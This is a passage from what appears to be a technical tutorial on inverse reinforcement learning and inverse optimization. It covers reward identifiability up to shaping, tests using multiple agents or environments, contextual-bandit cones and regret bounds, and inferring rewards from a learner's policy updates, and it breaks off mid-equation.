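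Economists had reached this result earlier, in work on dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager of a bus company, decided when to replace engines. In Rust's model the manager makes no mistakes. Each option has an extra random payoff that the manager sees and the observer does not, and for a suitable distribution of these payoffs the choices follow the softmax formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the proof that behaviour in such a model determines the reward only up to a potential for each state. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero, which supplies exactly the N missing numbers. But the choice of what to fix can affect predictions. In the two-state example, fixing the reward for staying at zero gives the shaped reward, which makes wrong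 predictions once the way from A to B closes.

### A second discount factor or a second environment

A shaping bonus contains the discount factor, so it cancels only for agents with that discount factor. The observer can therefore detect it by watching an agent with a different one. Suppose a second agent has the same reward and λ but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. From A, it heads for B 62 per cent of the time under the true reward, but would do so about 99 per cent of the time under the shaped reward in the second column.

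The observer can also solve for the reward directly. Let D be v(B) − v(A) for the first agent. By the reward formula, crossing from A pays 0.9(1 − D) more than staying there, and staying at B pays 0.9 + 0.1D more than staying at A. The true reward has D = 1, the shaped one has D = −9, and the first agent's behaviour fits both. For the second agent, with its own difference D̃, the same two quantities are 0.5(1 − D̃) and 0.5 + 0.5D̃. The two agents share a reward, so

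0.9(1 − D) = 0.5(1 − D̃)

0.9 + 0.1D = 0.5 + 0.5D̃

Adding the two lines gives 1.8 − 0.8D = 1, so D = 1. The observer now knows all four rewards up to a constant.

The discount factors need to be far apart. In this example, D equals the difference between the two agents' log-odds of heading for B (0.9 and 0.5) divided by the difference between their discount factors. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the observer divides by 0.4. With 0.9 and 0.89, it would divide by 0.01, multiplying any error in the estimated log-odds by 100. Cao and colleagues give the same warning for the general case.

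A change in the environment can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. Suppose the second agent is as patient as the first but cannot move from A to B, so both of its actions at A leave it there. Under the true reward, the two actions are equally good, and the agent picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the agent still earns 9 for each attempt to move to B, so it chooses to stay only about once in 8,000 times.

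Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two agents share a reward and their situations differ enough, then either exactly one reward fits both, up to a constant, or none does. If none does, some assumption was wrong. They tested the method on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Given the exact transitions and the exact policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95, a numerical search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but returned the wrong reward. After they added an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs of the search recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

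Few real cases come to mind in which two people are known to have the same reward and different, known discount factors. A changing environment is more realistic. A driver's preferences probably stay the same when a road closes, so observing one driver before and after the closure can replace observing two agents.

### A rank test for two agents

How different is different enough? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that the observer can run before collecting any behaviour. Let P_a and P̃_a be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the two blocks

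[ I − γP_a , I − γ̃P̃_a ]

side by side, and stack the results for all K actions. The matrix has NK rows and 2N columns, one for each unknown value of each agent. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix, the number of independent columns, is 2N − 1. It can never be 2N, because of the constant. In both of the two-agent examples above the rank is 3, as the test requires for two states.

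If only the discount factor differs, a simpler test is whether the differences between the first action's transition table and each of the others, stacked into one matrix, have rank N − 1. Rolland and colleagues note that this is also the condition for recovering a reward from a single agent when the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, a state-only reward means that crossing from A earns the same reward as staying there, so 0.9(1 − D) = 0 and D = 1. An agent with such a reward must head for B equally often from A and from B, so unequal frequencies would refute the state-only assumption. Equal frequencies don't confirm it, because the shaped reward produces them too.

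The observer usually has to estimate the transition tables, and tiny errors can raise the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test with a safety margin. If no table is off by more than ε, the matrix of estimates passes when its second-smallest singular value (a measure of how far the matrix is from losing another rank) exceeds ε√(2K) times the larger discount factor.

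On 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 2 × 18 − 1 = 35. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares in which the agents' moves did not go as intended with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other.

It always fails if part of the state is beyond the agent's control, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days doesn't affect the agent's choices, whatever its discount factor and however the weather behaves, so observing even an unlimited number of agents would not reveal the bonus. This is a serious limit, since most practical problems involve factors such as prices, demand and weather.

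The missing part of the reward may not matter for prediction, though. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if watching another agent there would not narrow down the reward further. Otherwise, some reward that fits the first two environments gives the wrong behaviour in the third. They tested this on a grid with wind, where the state includes the wind's direction. Watching agents under different wind patterns narrowed down the reward until there were four agents, and further agents added nothing. The reward recovered from those four was wrong, but a program trained on it behaved optimally under a new wind pattern.

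Linear features can remove the ambiguity. The observer adds d columns to the matrix, one for each feature, and extra rows requiring the shared reward to be a weighted sum of the features. If some combination of the features is constant, the required rank becomes 2N + d − 1. If none is, the required rank is 2N + d, and meeting it lets the observer recover θ exactly, because changing θ cannot add a constant to the reward.

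Rolland and colleagues applied this to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, and the plain test gave a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the rank rose to 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

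### Linear features in a single environment

If features help so much, an observer may not need a second environment. Two parameters θ and θ′ produce the same softmax behaviour exactly when their rewards differ by a shaping bonus, which means that for some Φ

⟨θ′ − θ, x(s, a)⟩ = γ Σ P(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for every state and action

So θ is identifiable if no combination of the features is a shaping bonus, except the one with all weights zero. A grid of 25 squares with four actions has 100 rewards, and shaping can change them in only 25 independent ways. Ten features picked without regard to shaping would almost certainly meet this condition.

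But people don't pick features that way. Suppose the two-state example has two features, one that is 1 whenever the agent is at B, and another that is 1 for crossing to B, −1 for crossing back, and 0 for staying. The observer finds a weight of 1 if it uses only the first feature and 9 if it uses only the second. With both, it can't distinguish between θ = (1, 0), θ = (0, 9) and every mixture of the two, because −1 times the first feature plus 9 times the second is exactly a shaping bonus. A driving model has the same problem if it has one feature for being in the right-hand lane and another for moving into or out of it.

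*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) describes this overlap for agents with a fixed number of steps. A deadline helps the observer even without features, provided the reward doesn't change over time. With one step left the agent considers only immediate rewards, and with two left it also considers the next state, so its policy changes as the deadline approaches. Comparing its policies at different times is much like comparing the policies of agents with different discount factors.

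On a 5 × 5 grid with 15 steps, Shehab and colleagues found that the policy determined the reward up to a constant. This was no longer true when they prevented the agent from staying in the same square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, the agent then alternates between black and white squares, and a bonus for white squares adds the same amount to every path from a given start. Part of the reward also remained undetermined when walls limited the agent's movements.

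They then supposed that the reward depended only on the distances to a burger restaurant and a charging station. This settled the reward in all four layouts that they tried on a grid with such a wall. In three the observer could recover it exactly, and in the other up to a constant. (A constant can arise if the two landmarks are in opposite corners, where the two distances always add up to 8.)

These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) estimate θ from m recorded trajectories, using the feature-matching method of maximum causal entropy, and study how quickly the estimate improves as m grows. If θ is identifiable, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so four times as much data halves the typical error. If outcomes are deterministic and the agent is truly softmax, the squared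 error is on the order of λd/m, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

Their measure of error gives little weight to changes in θ that hardly affect behaviour, so the error can be small even when the estimate is far off for a feature that barely affects the agent's choices. Their analysis also shows that the combinations of features an observer can't identify are the same for every θ. They depend on the environment and the features, so the observer can look for them without knowing what the agent wants.

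*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the case where the reward is not identifiable. It uses least squares to select one reward compatible with the agent's choices and bounds the error in estimating it. More data brings the observer's estimate closer to the selected reward, which may not be the agent's own.

### Rewards that seldom change or have few ingredients

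The deadline argument fails if the agent's reward can change at every step. For example, a thirsty animal may want water first and then, after drinking, want to go home. With a changing reward, the observer can choose a new v at each step, so the number of unknowns grows with the length of the task. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, make up for the missing information by assuming that the reward is simple.

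One version of the assumption is that the reward changes as few times as possible. A greedy algorithm for this case starts at the last step and works backwards, extending the current stretch for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout it. When no single reward can, the algorithm starts a new stretch. It provably finds the smallest possible number of changes in a manageable amount of computing time.

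The algorithm was tested on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes at the right times. Given samples, it needed 8 million trajectories to do as well, and few observers of people or animals will have even 1 million recordings of the same task. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1, because the less precise data were compatible with a reward that changed fewer times.

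The other version of the assumption is that all the rewards are mixtures of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. If two features generate all the rewards, a matrix of the rewards with one column for each time step has a rank of at most 2. Finding the compatible matrix of lowest rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that ordinary optimization software can handle.

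In their test, the agent's desires for home and for water drifted over time, and the method recovered both features from the exact policy. They then used the recovered reward to predict the agent's behaviour on a grid with new walls. Its log-likelihood score was −1.2516, against −1.2495 for the true reward and −1.3236 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (closer to zero is better). The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the maximum-entropy version had to fit a fixed reward to an agent whose reward drifted.

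The theorem guarantees that the greedy algorithm finds the fewest reward changes that explain the behaviour, but not that it recovers the true reward. If an agent's desires change often, but a steadier reward would produce the same behaviour, the algorithm returns the steadier one. Whether that is a good guess depends on what the observer knows about the agent from other sources.

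## An agent that already knows a linear reward, offered changing options

Reward shaping works only because an agent in an MDP can steer. A bonus for reaching a state affects behaviour if some actions lead there more often than others, and in a contextual bandit none do. If we call the options on offer in one round, with their features, the context s, then the next context arrives with probability P(s′|s) whatever the agent picks. The value of an option is

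Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V*(s′)

The sum is the same for every option in the round, so it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. A settled agent therefore takes the option with the highest immediate reward, however patient it is.

The reward formula for a softmax agent becomes simpler for the same reason. The terms in v no longer depend on the action, so they merge into one number c(s) per context:

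r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + c(s)

With N contexts, the observer still has N unknown numbers, as in the MDP. In the MDP, those numbers could produce a shaped reward that gave wrong predictions once a road closed. Here, each number raises or lowers the reward of every option in its context by the same amount, so it never changes a choice, even if someone changes the discount factor or withdraws an option.

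This still leaves θ largely unknown. If the observer treats every context separately, an optimal agent reveals the best option in each context, and a softmax agent reveals the differences in reward between the options there. The observer learns nothing about contexts that haven't come up yet, and in practice most contexts are new, since no two patients or shopping trips are quite alike. The linear reward model applies the same θ in every context, so the observer can use choices in past contexts to learn about rewards in new ones.

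### A cone of compatible rewards

When an optimal agent picks an option with features x and rejects one with features x′, the observer learns that

⟨θ, x − x′⟩ ≥ 0

An agent that picks one option out of ten gives the observer nine such inequalities. They resemble Ng and Russell's optimality conditions, but the observer doesn't need transition probabilities to write them down.

Suppose the options are baskets of fruit, and the two features are the number of apples and the number of pears. The agent values an apple at 0.8 and a pear at 0.6, so θ = (0.8, 0.6). As an arrow on a graph with apples along the horizontal axis, θ points 36.9 degrees above the horizontal. The observer sees four choices:

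| Offer | Value to the agent | Pick | What it shows | Angle of θ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple or 1 pear | 0.8 or 0.6 | apple | θ₁ > θ₂ | −135° to 45° |
| 1 apple or 2 pears | 0.8 or 1.2 | pears | θ₁ < 2θ₂ | 26.6° to 45° |
| 3 apples or 5 pears | 2.4 or 3.0 | pears | 3θ₁ < 5θ₂ | 31.0° to 45° |
| 4 apples or 5 pears | 3.2 or 3.0 | apples | 4θ₁ > 5θ₂ | 31.0° to 38.7° |

The strict inequalities assume that the agent was never indifferent. The first two choices alone show that the agent likes both fruits, which the observer did not assume. A pear is actually worth 0.75 of an apple to the agent, and after all four choices the observer knows that the figure is between 0.6 and 0.8.

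The choices don't determine the length of θ, because (8, 6) and (80, 60) fit them as well as (0.8, 0.6) does. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) describe the compatible parameters as a cone, meaning that if θ is in the set, so is every positive multiple of it. They keep one parameter from each ray and exclude θ = 0.

The observer can use the cone to predict some new choices but not others. Every θ in the cone gives 5 apples a higher reward than 6 pears, so the agent will choose the apples. Its choice between 2 apples and 3 pears depends on whether a pear is worth more than two-thirds of an apple, which the observer doesn't know.

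### When the choices determine the direction

To find the exact direction, the observer needs, for each wrong direction, an offer where it predicts a different choice from the agent's. For example, the parameter (1, 0.7) fits all four choices above, but it favours 8 apples over 11 pears, while the agent would take the pears (6.6 against 6.4). The most informative offers are those whose options the agent values almost equally, but the observer can't tell in advance which those are. The observer can still find the direction if the differences between the options' features eventually point in every direction.

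This fails if the options always share a feature, like the films that were all in English. It can also fail if a combination of features is fixed. If every basket holds exactly ten pieces of fruit, an extra apple always means one pear fewer, and we can learn only that the agent prefers apples to pears. It might value a pear at 0.6 or hate pears. Characteristics of the chooser, such as age, also cancel, since they are the same for every option. They matter only if they change the weight on something that varies, as when older travellers mind stairs more.

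Too few distinct contexts also leave the direction of θ uncertain. If an optimal agent faces a finite list of offers and is never indifferent, θ satisfies every inequality strictly, so a small enough tilt of θ changes none of the choices. Repeating the four fruit offers a million times would still only narrow the angle to between 31.0 and 38.7 degrees.

In the extreme case, the agent chooses among the same slot machines in every round. The observer then learns only which machine is best, unless the agent sometimes plays the others because its choices are noisy or it is still learning.

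### Noisy choices

Under softmax choice, the log-odds of two options are linear in the reward parameter:

log [ π(x) / π(x′) ] = ⟨θ/λ, x − x′⟩

If λ = 1 in the fruit example, the agent takes 1 apple over 1 pear 55 per cent of the time, and 1 apple over 2 pears 40 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 0.2 and −0.4, so

θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.2

θ₁ − 2θ₂ = −0.4

and the observer gets θ = (0.8, 0.6) exactly. Two offers, repeated often enough, do what no finite list of offers could do with an optimal agent. In general the observer needs d offers with linearly independent feature differences, where d is the number of features. Baskets of ten still fail this test, though the observer now learns that an apple is worth 0.2 more than a pear and not just that it is worth more. With unchanging slot machines, the observer learns every gap.

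All of this gives θ/λ, so the observer still needs to know λ to find the length of θ.

Daniel McFadden turned this model into a standard statistical method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974). In McFadden's account, an option is worth ⟨θ, x⟩ plus a random amount that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. If these amounts are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, the choices follow the softmax formula. With λ set to 1, the observer picks the θ that maximizes the log-likelihood of the recorded choices x₁, x₂, …:

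L(θ) = Σ over rounds t of [ ⟨θ, x_t⟩ − log Σ over options x in round t of exp⟨θ, x⟩ ]

This function has no local maxima lower than the global one, so gradient ascent can find the maximum. There, the average features of the options the agent chose equal the average the model predicts. This is the one-step version of the feature matching in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The method breaks down if the agent makes no mistakes. For any θ inside the cone from the fruit table, making θ longer makes the four choices more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. The method also depends on the random amounts being independent. McFadden discussed a population in which two-thirds travel by car and one-third by bus. If a second, identical bus service starts, the formula predicts that the car's share will drop to a half. More plausibly, the bus passengers split between the two services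 and the drivers keep driving. An observer who fitted the formula to the new shares would find odds of 4 to 1 for the car over each bus, up from 2 to 1, and would overestimate how much people dislike buses.

Charles Manski proposed a method that doesn't need the softmax formula in *Maximum Score Estimation of the Stochastic Utility Model of Choice* (1975). With two options per round, the observer chooses the θ for which the option with the higher reward is most often the one the agent picked. This works for many kinds of noise, provided the agent picks the better option more than half the time. But the method uses only which option the agent favours, not how strongly, so it recovers only the direction of θ and needs offers as varied as those needed for an optimal agent.

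It also converges more slowly. Kim and Pollard (1990) showed in *Cube Root Asymptotics* that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for McFadden's method. The softmax model's faster rate, its estimate of the length of θ/λ and its ability to work with only a few offers all depend on its assumption about noise, which makes choice frequencies an accurate measure of how much better one option is than another.

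### What the remaining uncertainty costs

An observer who wants to predict an optimal agent's choices, or make equally good ones, doesn't need the cone to close. Fatemi and colleagues consider an observer who has seen T choices and picks a compatible θ by a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest one in a suitably normalized set. If new contexts come from the same distribution as the old ones, then with probability at least 1 − β the agent's next choice will fail to be optimal under the observer's θ at most this often:

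2(d + log(1/β)) / T

With 10 features, 1,000 choices and β = 0.05, that is 2.6 per cent of the time. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, so it holds even if there are infinitely many. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that the rate d/T is the best possible.

The agent's choice can be optimal under the observer's θ and still tie with other options. In one of their examples, the agent sets two dials, each anywhere from −1 to 1. It always turns the first dial up to 1, and it turns the second up or down depending on whether a light is on. If θ puts all its weight on the first dial, every choice the agent will ever make is optimal, but all settings of the second dial score equally. An observer who relied on this θ would have to guess how the agent will set the second dial.

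This parameter lies on the edge of the cone. Fatemi and colleagues avoid such cases by choosing the θ furthest from the edges, and prove that the observer then picks the agent's exact option with an error rate still on the order of d/T.

Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (*Contextual Inverse Optimization*, 2021; published in *Operations Research* in 2025) drop the assumption that new contexts resemble old ones. They ask how much reward the observer could lose on the worst possible next offer. To make losses comparable, they give θ a length of 1 and scale the features so that no two options are more than 1 apart. The observer can then lose at most 1 on any choice.

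The observer finds the narrowest round cone that contains all the compatible parameters and acts as if θ pointed along its axis. If the angle α between the axis and the side of the cone is less than 90 degrees, the loss is at most sin α. For every such α, there are cases where no other rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

In the fruit example, the compatible angles after two choices run from 26.6 to 45 degrees. The axis is midway between them, so α is 9.2 degrees and the observer can lose at most 0.16. After four choices, α is 3.8 degrees and the maximum loss is 0.067. The observer can therefore act almost as well as the agent without knowing whether a pear is worth 0.6 or 0.8 of an apple.

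### Recommending first and seeing the choice afterwards

Besbes and colleagues also study an observer who must act while gathering data. In their example, a program recommends a treatment for each patient, and a senior doctor later records what they would have done. The program receives no data on how well either treatment worked. Its regret is the total reward, measured by the doctor's θ, that it loses by recommending its own choices instead of the doctor's.

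With more than two features, an observer that recomputes the axis of the cone for every patient and uses it as the estimate can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. This is because the axis can lie on the edge of the set of compatible parameters. An adversary can then offer two options that are almost tied under the observer's estimate but clearly different for the doctor. The observer picks the wrong one, and the doctor's correction rules out only a small part of the set, so the adversary can keep doing this.

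Besbes and colleagues fix this by enclosing the set in a smoother cone, whose axis is always well inside it, and leaving the cone unchanged after rounds in which the loss must have been small. An adversary then can't cause a large loss without revealing useful information. Regret grows at most in proportion to d⁴ log T. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to d log T, but its method needs more computation per round as T grows. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) achieved the same bound with computation per round that doesn't depend on T.

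Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, reached the same d log T with a very simple procedure called CoRectron. The observer keeps a running total G, which starts at zero, and a matrix A, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. In each round it does the following:

1. Compute the estimate A⁻¹G and recommend the option that scores highest under it.
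2. See what the agent picks, and subtract the features of the recommended option from those of the agent's pick. Call the difference g.
3. Add g to G, and add the matrix ggᵀ to A.

If the agent and the observer agree, g is zero and the estimate doesn't change. In the fruit example, A starts as the identity matrix and the observer's first recommendation, which is arbitrary, is the pear. The agent picks the apple, so g = (1, −1) and the estimate becomes (0.33, −0.33). The observer then recommends 1 apple over 2 pears, but the agent takes the pears, and the estimate becomes (0.33, 0.33). The observer's third recommendation matches the agent's choice. On the fourth offer, the observer recommends 5 pears, the agent takes 4 apples, and the estimate becomes (0.53, 0.27).

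That last estimate points 26.6 degrees above the horizontal, which is outside the cone. It would even get the third offer wrong if that offer came up again. CoRectron guarantees that losses become rare in the long run, but its estimate at any moment may be a poor guide to what the agent wants.

Sakaue tested CoRectron on choosing 5 items out of 10, with contexts described by 10 numbers, over 10,000 rounds. Two earlier methods, at their best settings, had more than twice its regret. If the agent makes mistakes and the gaps of its choices add up to D, the regret bound still holds with an added term on the order of √(D d log T).

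When Sakaue made the simulated agent choose worse, the observer's regret tended to fall. Regret compares the observer's choices with the agent's actual choices, so a worse agent is easier to match. An observer that matches a careless doctor, for example, can have low regret and still recommend poor treatments.

A bound that contains log T still allows the total loss to grow without limit as T increases. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the logarithm with an efficient method, so the total loss is at most proportional to d over any number of rounds. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowered this bound to below 13√d when θ and the options' features have length at most 1. An automated research system built on Google's Gemini 4 model found the proof, which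 has passed a check in the proof assistant Lean.

Both methods use disagreements between the recommended option and the agent's pick to decide which way to move the observer's estimate. Let p be that estimate, and let v be the direction from the recommended option to the agent's pick. The agent's pick is at least as good under θ, so ⟨θ, v⟩ ≥ 0. The recommended option is at least as good under p, so ⟨p, v⟩ ≤ 0. So θ lies at least as far along v as p does, and the observer can safely move its estimate in that direction, though it is difficult to choose how far.

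The observer records the directions in which it has already moved its estimate and takes shorter steps along them. In Cai and colleagues' method the record is permanent, so each entry can shorten later steps only slightly. Gupta and colleagues give each entry much more weight but delete it once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the entry was made. Without the deletions, the heavier entries could stop the estimate from moving. If every correction pointed the same way, the estimate would move at most 3/√d in total, and with ten or more features it might never reach θ.

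No method can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. Suppose a coin toss sets each of the d weights in θ to either 1/√d or −1/√d, and each of the first d rounds tests a different weight by offering a choice between one unit of that feature and minus one unit. Earlier rounds don't help the observer predict the sign of the weight being tested, so it chooses wrongly half the time and loses 2/√d with each wrong choice. The expected total loss is d × ½ × 2/√d = √d.

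An observer may even do better by not requiring its estimate of θ to fit every past choice. Fatemi and colleagues found a problem in which a broad class of estimators that always fit every past choice has regret of at least order d log(T/d), even when contexts are drawn at random. Gupta and colleagues' method avoids that growth, probably because it never rules out any parameter.

None of these bounds implies that the observer has found θ. If the options within each round have identical features, regret is zero and the observer learns nothing about θ. Cai and colleagues say that recovering θ is impossible, since no data can distinguish parameters that lead to the same choices.

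### Good answers when many answers are correct

The fruit example assumed that the agent was never indifferent, but often an option the agent didn't choose is as good as the one it chose. A mathematics problem can have thousands of correct solutions, and a teacher who writes one isn't judging the others to be worse. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees one correct answer to each question and then has to answer new questions correctly, though not necessarily with the answers the teacher would give.

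They assume only that the true reward function, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, is on a known list of |R| candidates, which need not be linear. The agent may choose among the correct answers in any way, so the observer can't rely on how often the agent picks each one to measure anything.

Choosing a reward function that fits the data can fail even with two candidates. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B. Under one candidate only A is correct, and under the other both are. If the first candidate is true, the agent always answers A, which is also correct under the second, so no amount of data rules the second out. An observer who adopts it may answer B to every new question. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail in the same way. If the observer allows every policy that gives only correct answers under some candidate, the most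 likely policy reproduces the observed answers and can do anything on new questions.

The observer can avoid the problem by answering A, which is correct under both candidates. A longer list may contain no answer that suits every candidate, so Joshi and colleagues use a weighted vote. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and each round goes as follows:

1. The observer gives the answer for which the candidates that count it as correct have the largest total weight.
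2. The agent shows a correct answer.
3. The observer removes every candidate under which the agent's answer would be wrong.
4. Among the remaining candidates, it doubles the weight of those under which its own answer was wrong.

The observer never finds out whether its answer was correct, but it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. The candidates that double in weight are the ones that supported the agent's answer and not the observer's. Their total weight can't exceed that of the candidates that supported only the observer's answer, or the observer would have given the agent's answer instead. The observer removes the candidates that supported only its answer, so the total weight of all candidates never rises above its starting value, |R|. The true reward function is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|. With a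 million candidates, the observer makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions come up. Without the doubling, a majority vote can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

For m questions drawn at random, Joshi and colleagues turn this into a bound on the observer's average loss on a new question. If the agent always answers correctly, the loss is on the order of log|R|/m. If the agent's answers fall short of the best by Δ on average, the observer's loss relative to the agent is on the order of

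√(Δ log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

The second bound also covers rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, including linear ones if the observer rounds θ to a finite list of values. If θ is stored as d 32-bit numbers, log₂|R| is at most 32d, so the loss again shrinks roughly as d/m. But computing the vote exactly is impractical, because the observer must keep a separate weight for each of up to 2^(32d) candidates. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the vote for large models.

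## A reinforcement learner watched while its policy improves

Every agent so far has known its reward and followed one policy. A reinforcement learner starts with a poor policy and changes it many times as it receives rewards. An observer can compare each policy with the next and use the changes as evidence about the reward.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem with a story in which Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob watches, but he doesn't speak their language, so they can't explain the rules to him. The problem is whether he can work out the aim of the game and then outplay both of them. Bob can learn what to avoid from the bad moves that Alice makes and later stops making, whereas an expert would show him mostly good moves.

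### Two successive policies

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner improves its policy in a particular way. If its current policy is π₁, it works out what each action is worth, supposing that it follows π₁ afterwards:

Q₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Σ π₁(a′|s′) [ Q₁(s′, a′) − λ log π₁(a′|s′) ]

The sums run over next states s′ and next actions a′, and the logarithmic term is the softmax agent's entropy bonus. The learner's next policy, π₂, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q₁(s, a)/λ). This step is a soft policy improvement. A settled softmax agent is the special case in which the step leaves the policy unchanged.

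The observer can run the step backwards.

1. Taking logs gives λ log π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) − c(s), where c(s) is the same for every action in state s.
2. Subtracting c(s) from the values has the same effect as adding a shaping bonus to the reward. So λ log π₂ is the value of each action under π₁ for a shaped reward r̄.
3. Putting λ log π₂ and r̄ into the equation for Q₁, in place of Q₁ and r, and solving for r̄ gives

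r̄(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + γλ Σ P(s′|s, a) K(s′)

Here K(s) = Σ π₁(a|s) log[ π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s) ], summed over actions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in state s. It measures how much the policy changed in that state and is zero if it did not change. An observer who knows both policies, λ, γ and the transition probabilities can compute r̄, which equals the true reward up to shaping.

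The first term shows which actions the learner now favours, but the learner computed those preferences as if it would keep following its old policy. The second term corrects for this by giving extra credit to actions that lead to states where the policy has since changed.

In the two-state example with rewards 0 at A and 1 at B, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the learner starts with a policy that picks each move half the time at A but leaves B for A 90 per cent of the time. After one soft improvement, it chooses B as its next state 60 per cent of the time from either state. An agent that had finished learning with the same reward would do so 71 per cent of the time. The learner chooses B less often because it valued B under its old policy, which nearly always left B.

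The observer would conclude from log π₂ alone that moving to B is worth 0.42 more than moving to A. The divergence is 0.557 at B and 0.022 at A, so the second term adds 0.9 × (0.557 − 0.022) = 0.48. This brings the difference in reward to 0.90, from which the observer predicts that the learner will eventually move to B 71 per cent of the time, even though neither of the two policies it observed was optimal.

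Watching more improvements reduces noise but can't remove the ambiguity, because a learner with a shaped reward would go through the same sequence of policies. Jacq and colleagues note that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and every action has a deterministic outcome. These conditions aren't always enough, as in the earlier example of the chessboard grid with a bonus for white squares.

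### Tests with exact policies and with trajectories

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid with a reward of 10 at the goal. They gave the observer two exact policies, a completely random one that scored −19.7 and its soft improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

In practice the observer sees only trajectories. It then estimates each policy by maximum likelihood, applies the formula to each pair of successive policies, and looks for one reward that fits all the results, with a separate shaping term for each pair. In a second test, the observer saw 1,000 state-action pairs per policy, from learners that used four different methods:

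| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners and about as well as the fourth, although only the first learner behaved as the model assumes. The observer also assumed λ = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, but this mistake is harmless because λ multiplies the whole formula, so a wrong value only rescales the reward.

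The last test used simulated robots that learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The observer saw 2,048 state-action pairs per update. On a scale where the first policy it saw scores 0 and the last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner and 1.53 with a four-legged one. These scores are less impressive than they look because the learners had stopped early, and the observer started with a copy of the learner's last policy and trained for another 2 million steps. Copying alone, however, would have scored about 1.

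With a one-legged hopping robot, the observer scored −0.99, worse than the first policy it had seen. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

### A learner that follows a gradient

Soft improvement is a demanding assumption. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that many algorithms don't get better at every step, and neither do people. Their learner has a policy with adjustable parameters w, and it moves them in the direction that raises its expected return fastest:

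w_{t+1} = w_t + η_t × (gradient of the expected return at w_t)

The learning rate η_t sets the step length. A step that is too long can make the policy worse, so the model does not require every step to improve it.

Under the linear reward model, the expected return is ⟨θ, μ(w)⟩, where μ(w) holds the policy's feature expectations. Its gradient is M_t θ. The matrix M_t has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature, and each entry is the rate at which the feature's expected total rises with that parameter. Every update therefore gives the observer a set of linear equations:

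w_{t+1} − w_t = η_t M_t θ

Suppose that a driver is learning a racing circuit, and that the two features are progress and time spent off the track. One unit more speed on the straights adds 2 units of progress and no time off the track. One unit more speed in the corners adds 1 unit of progress and 3 of time off the track. With a learning rate of 0.1, the driver speeds up by 0.2 on the straights and slows down by 0.2 in the corners. Then

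0.1 × 2θ₁ = 0.2

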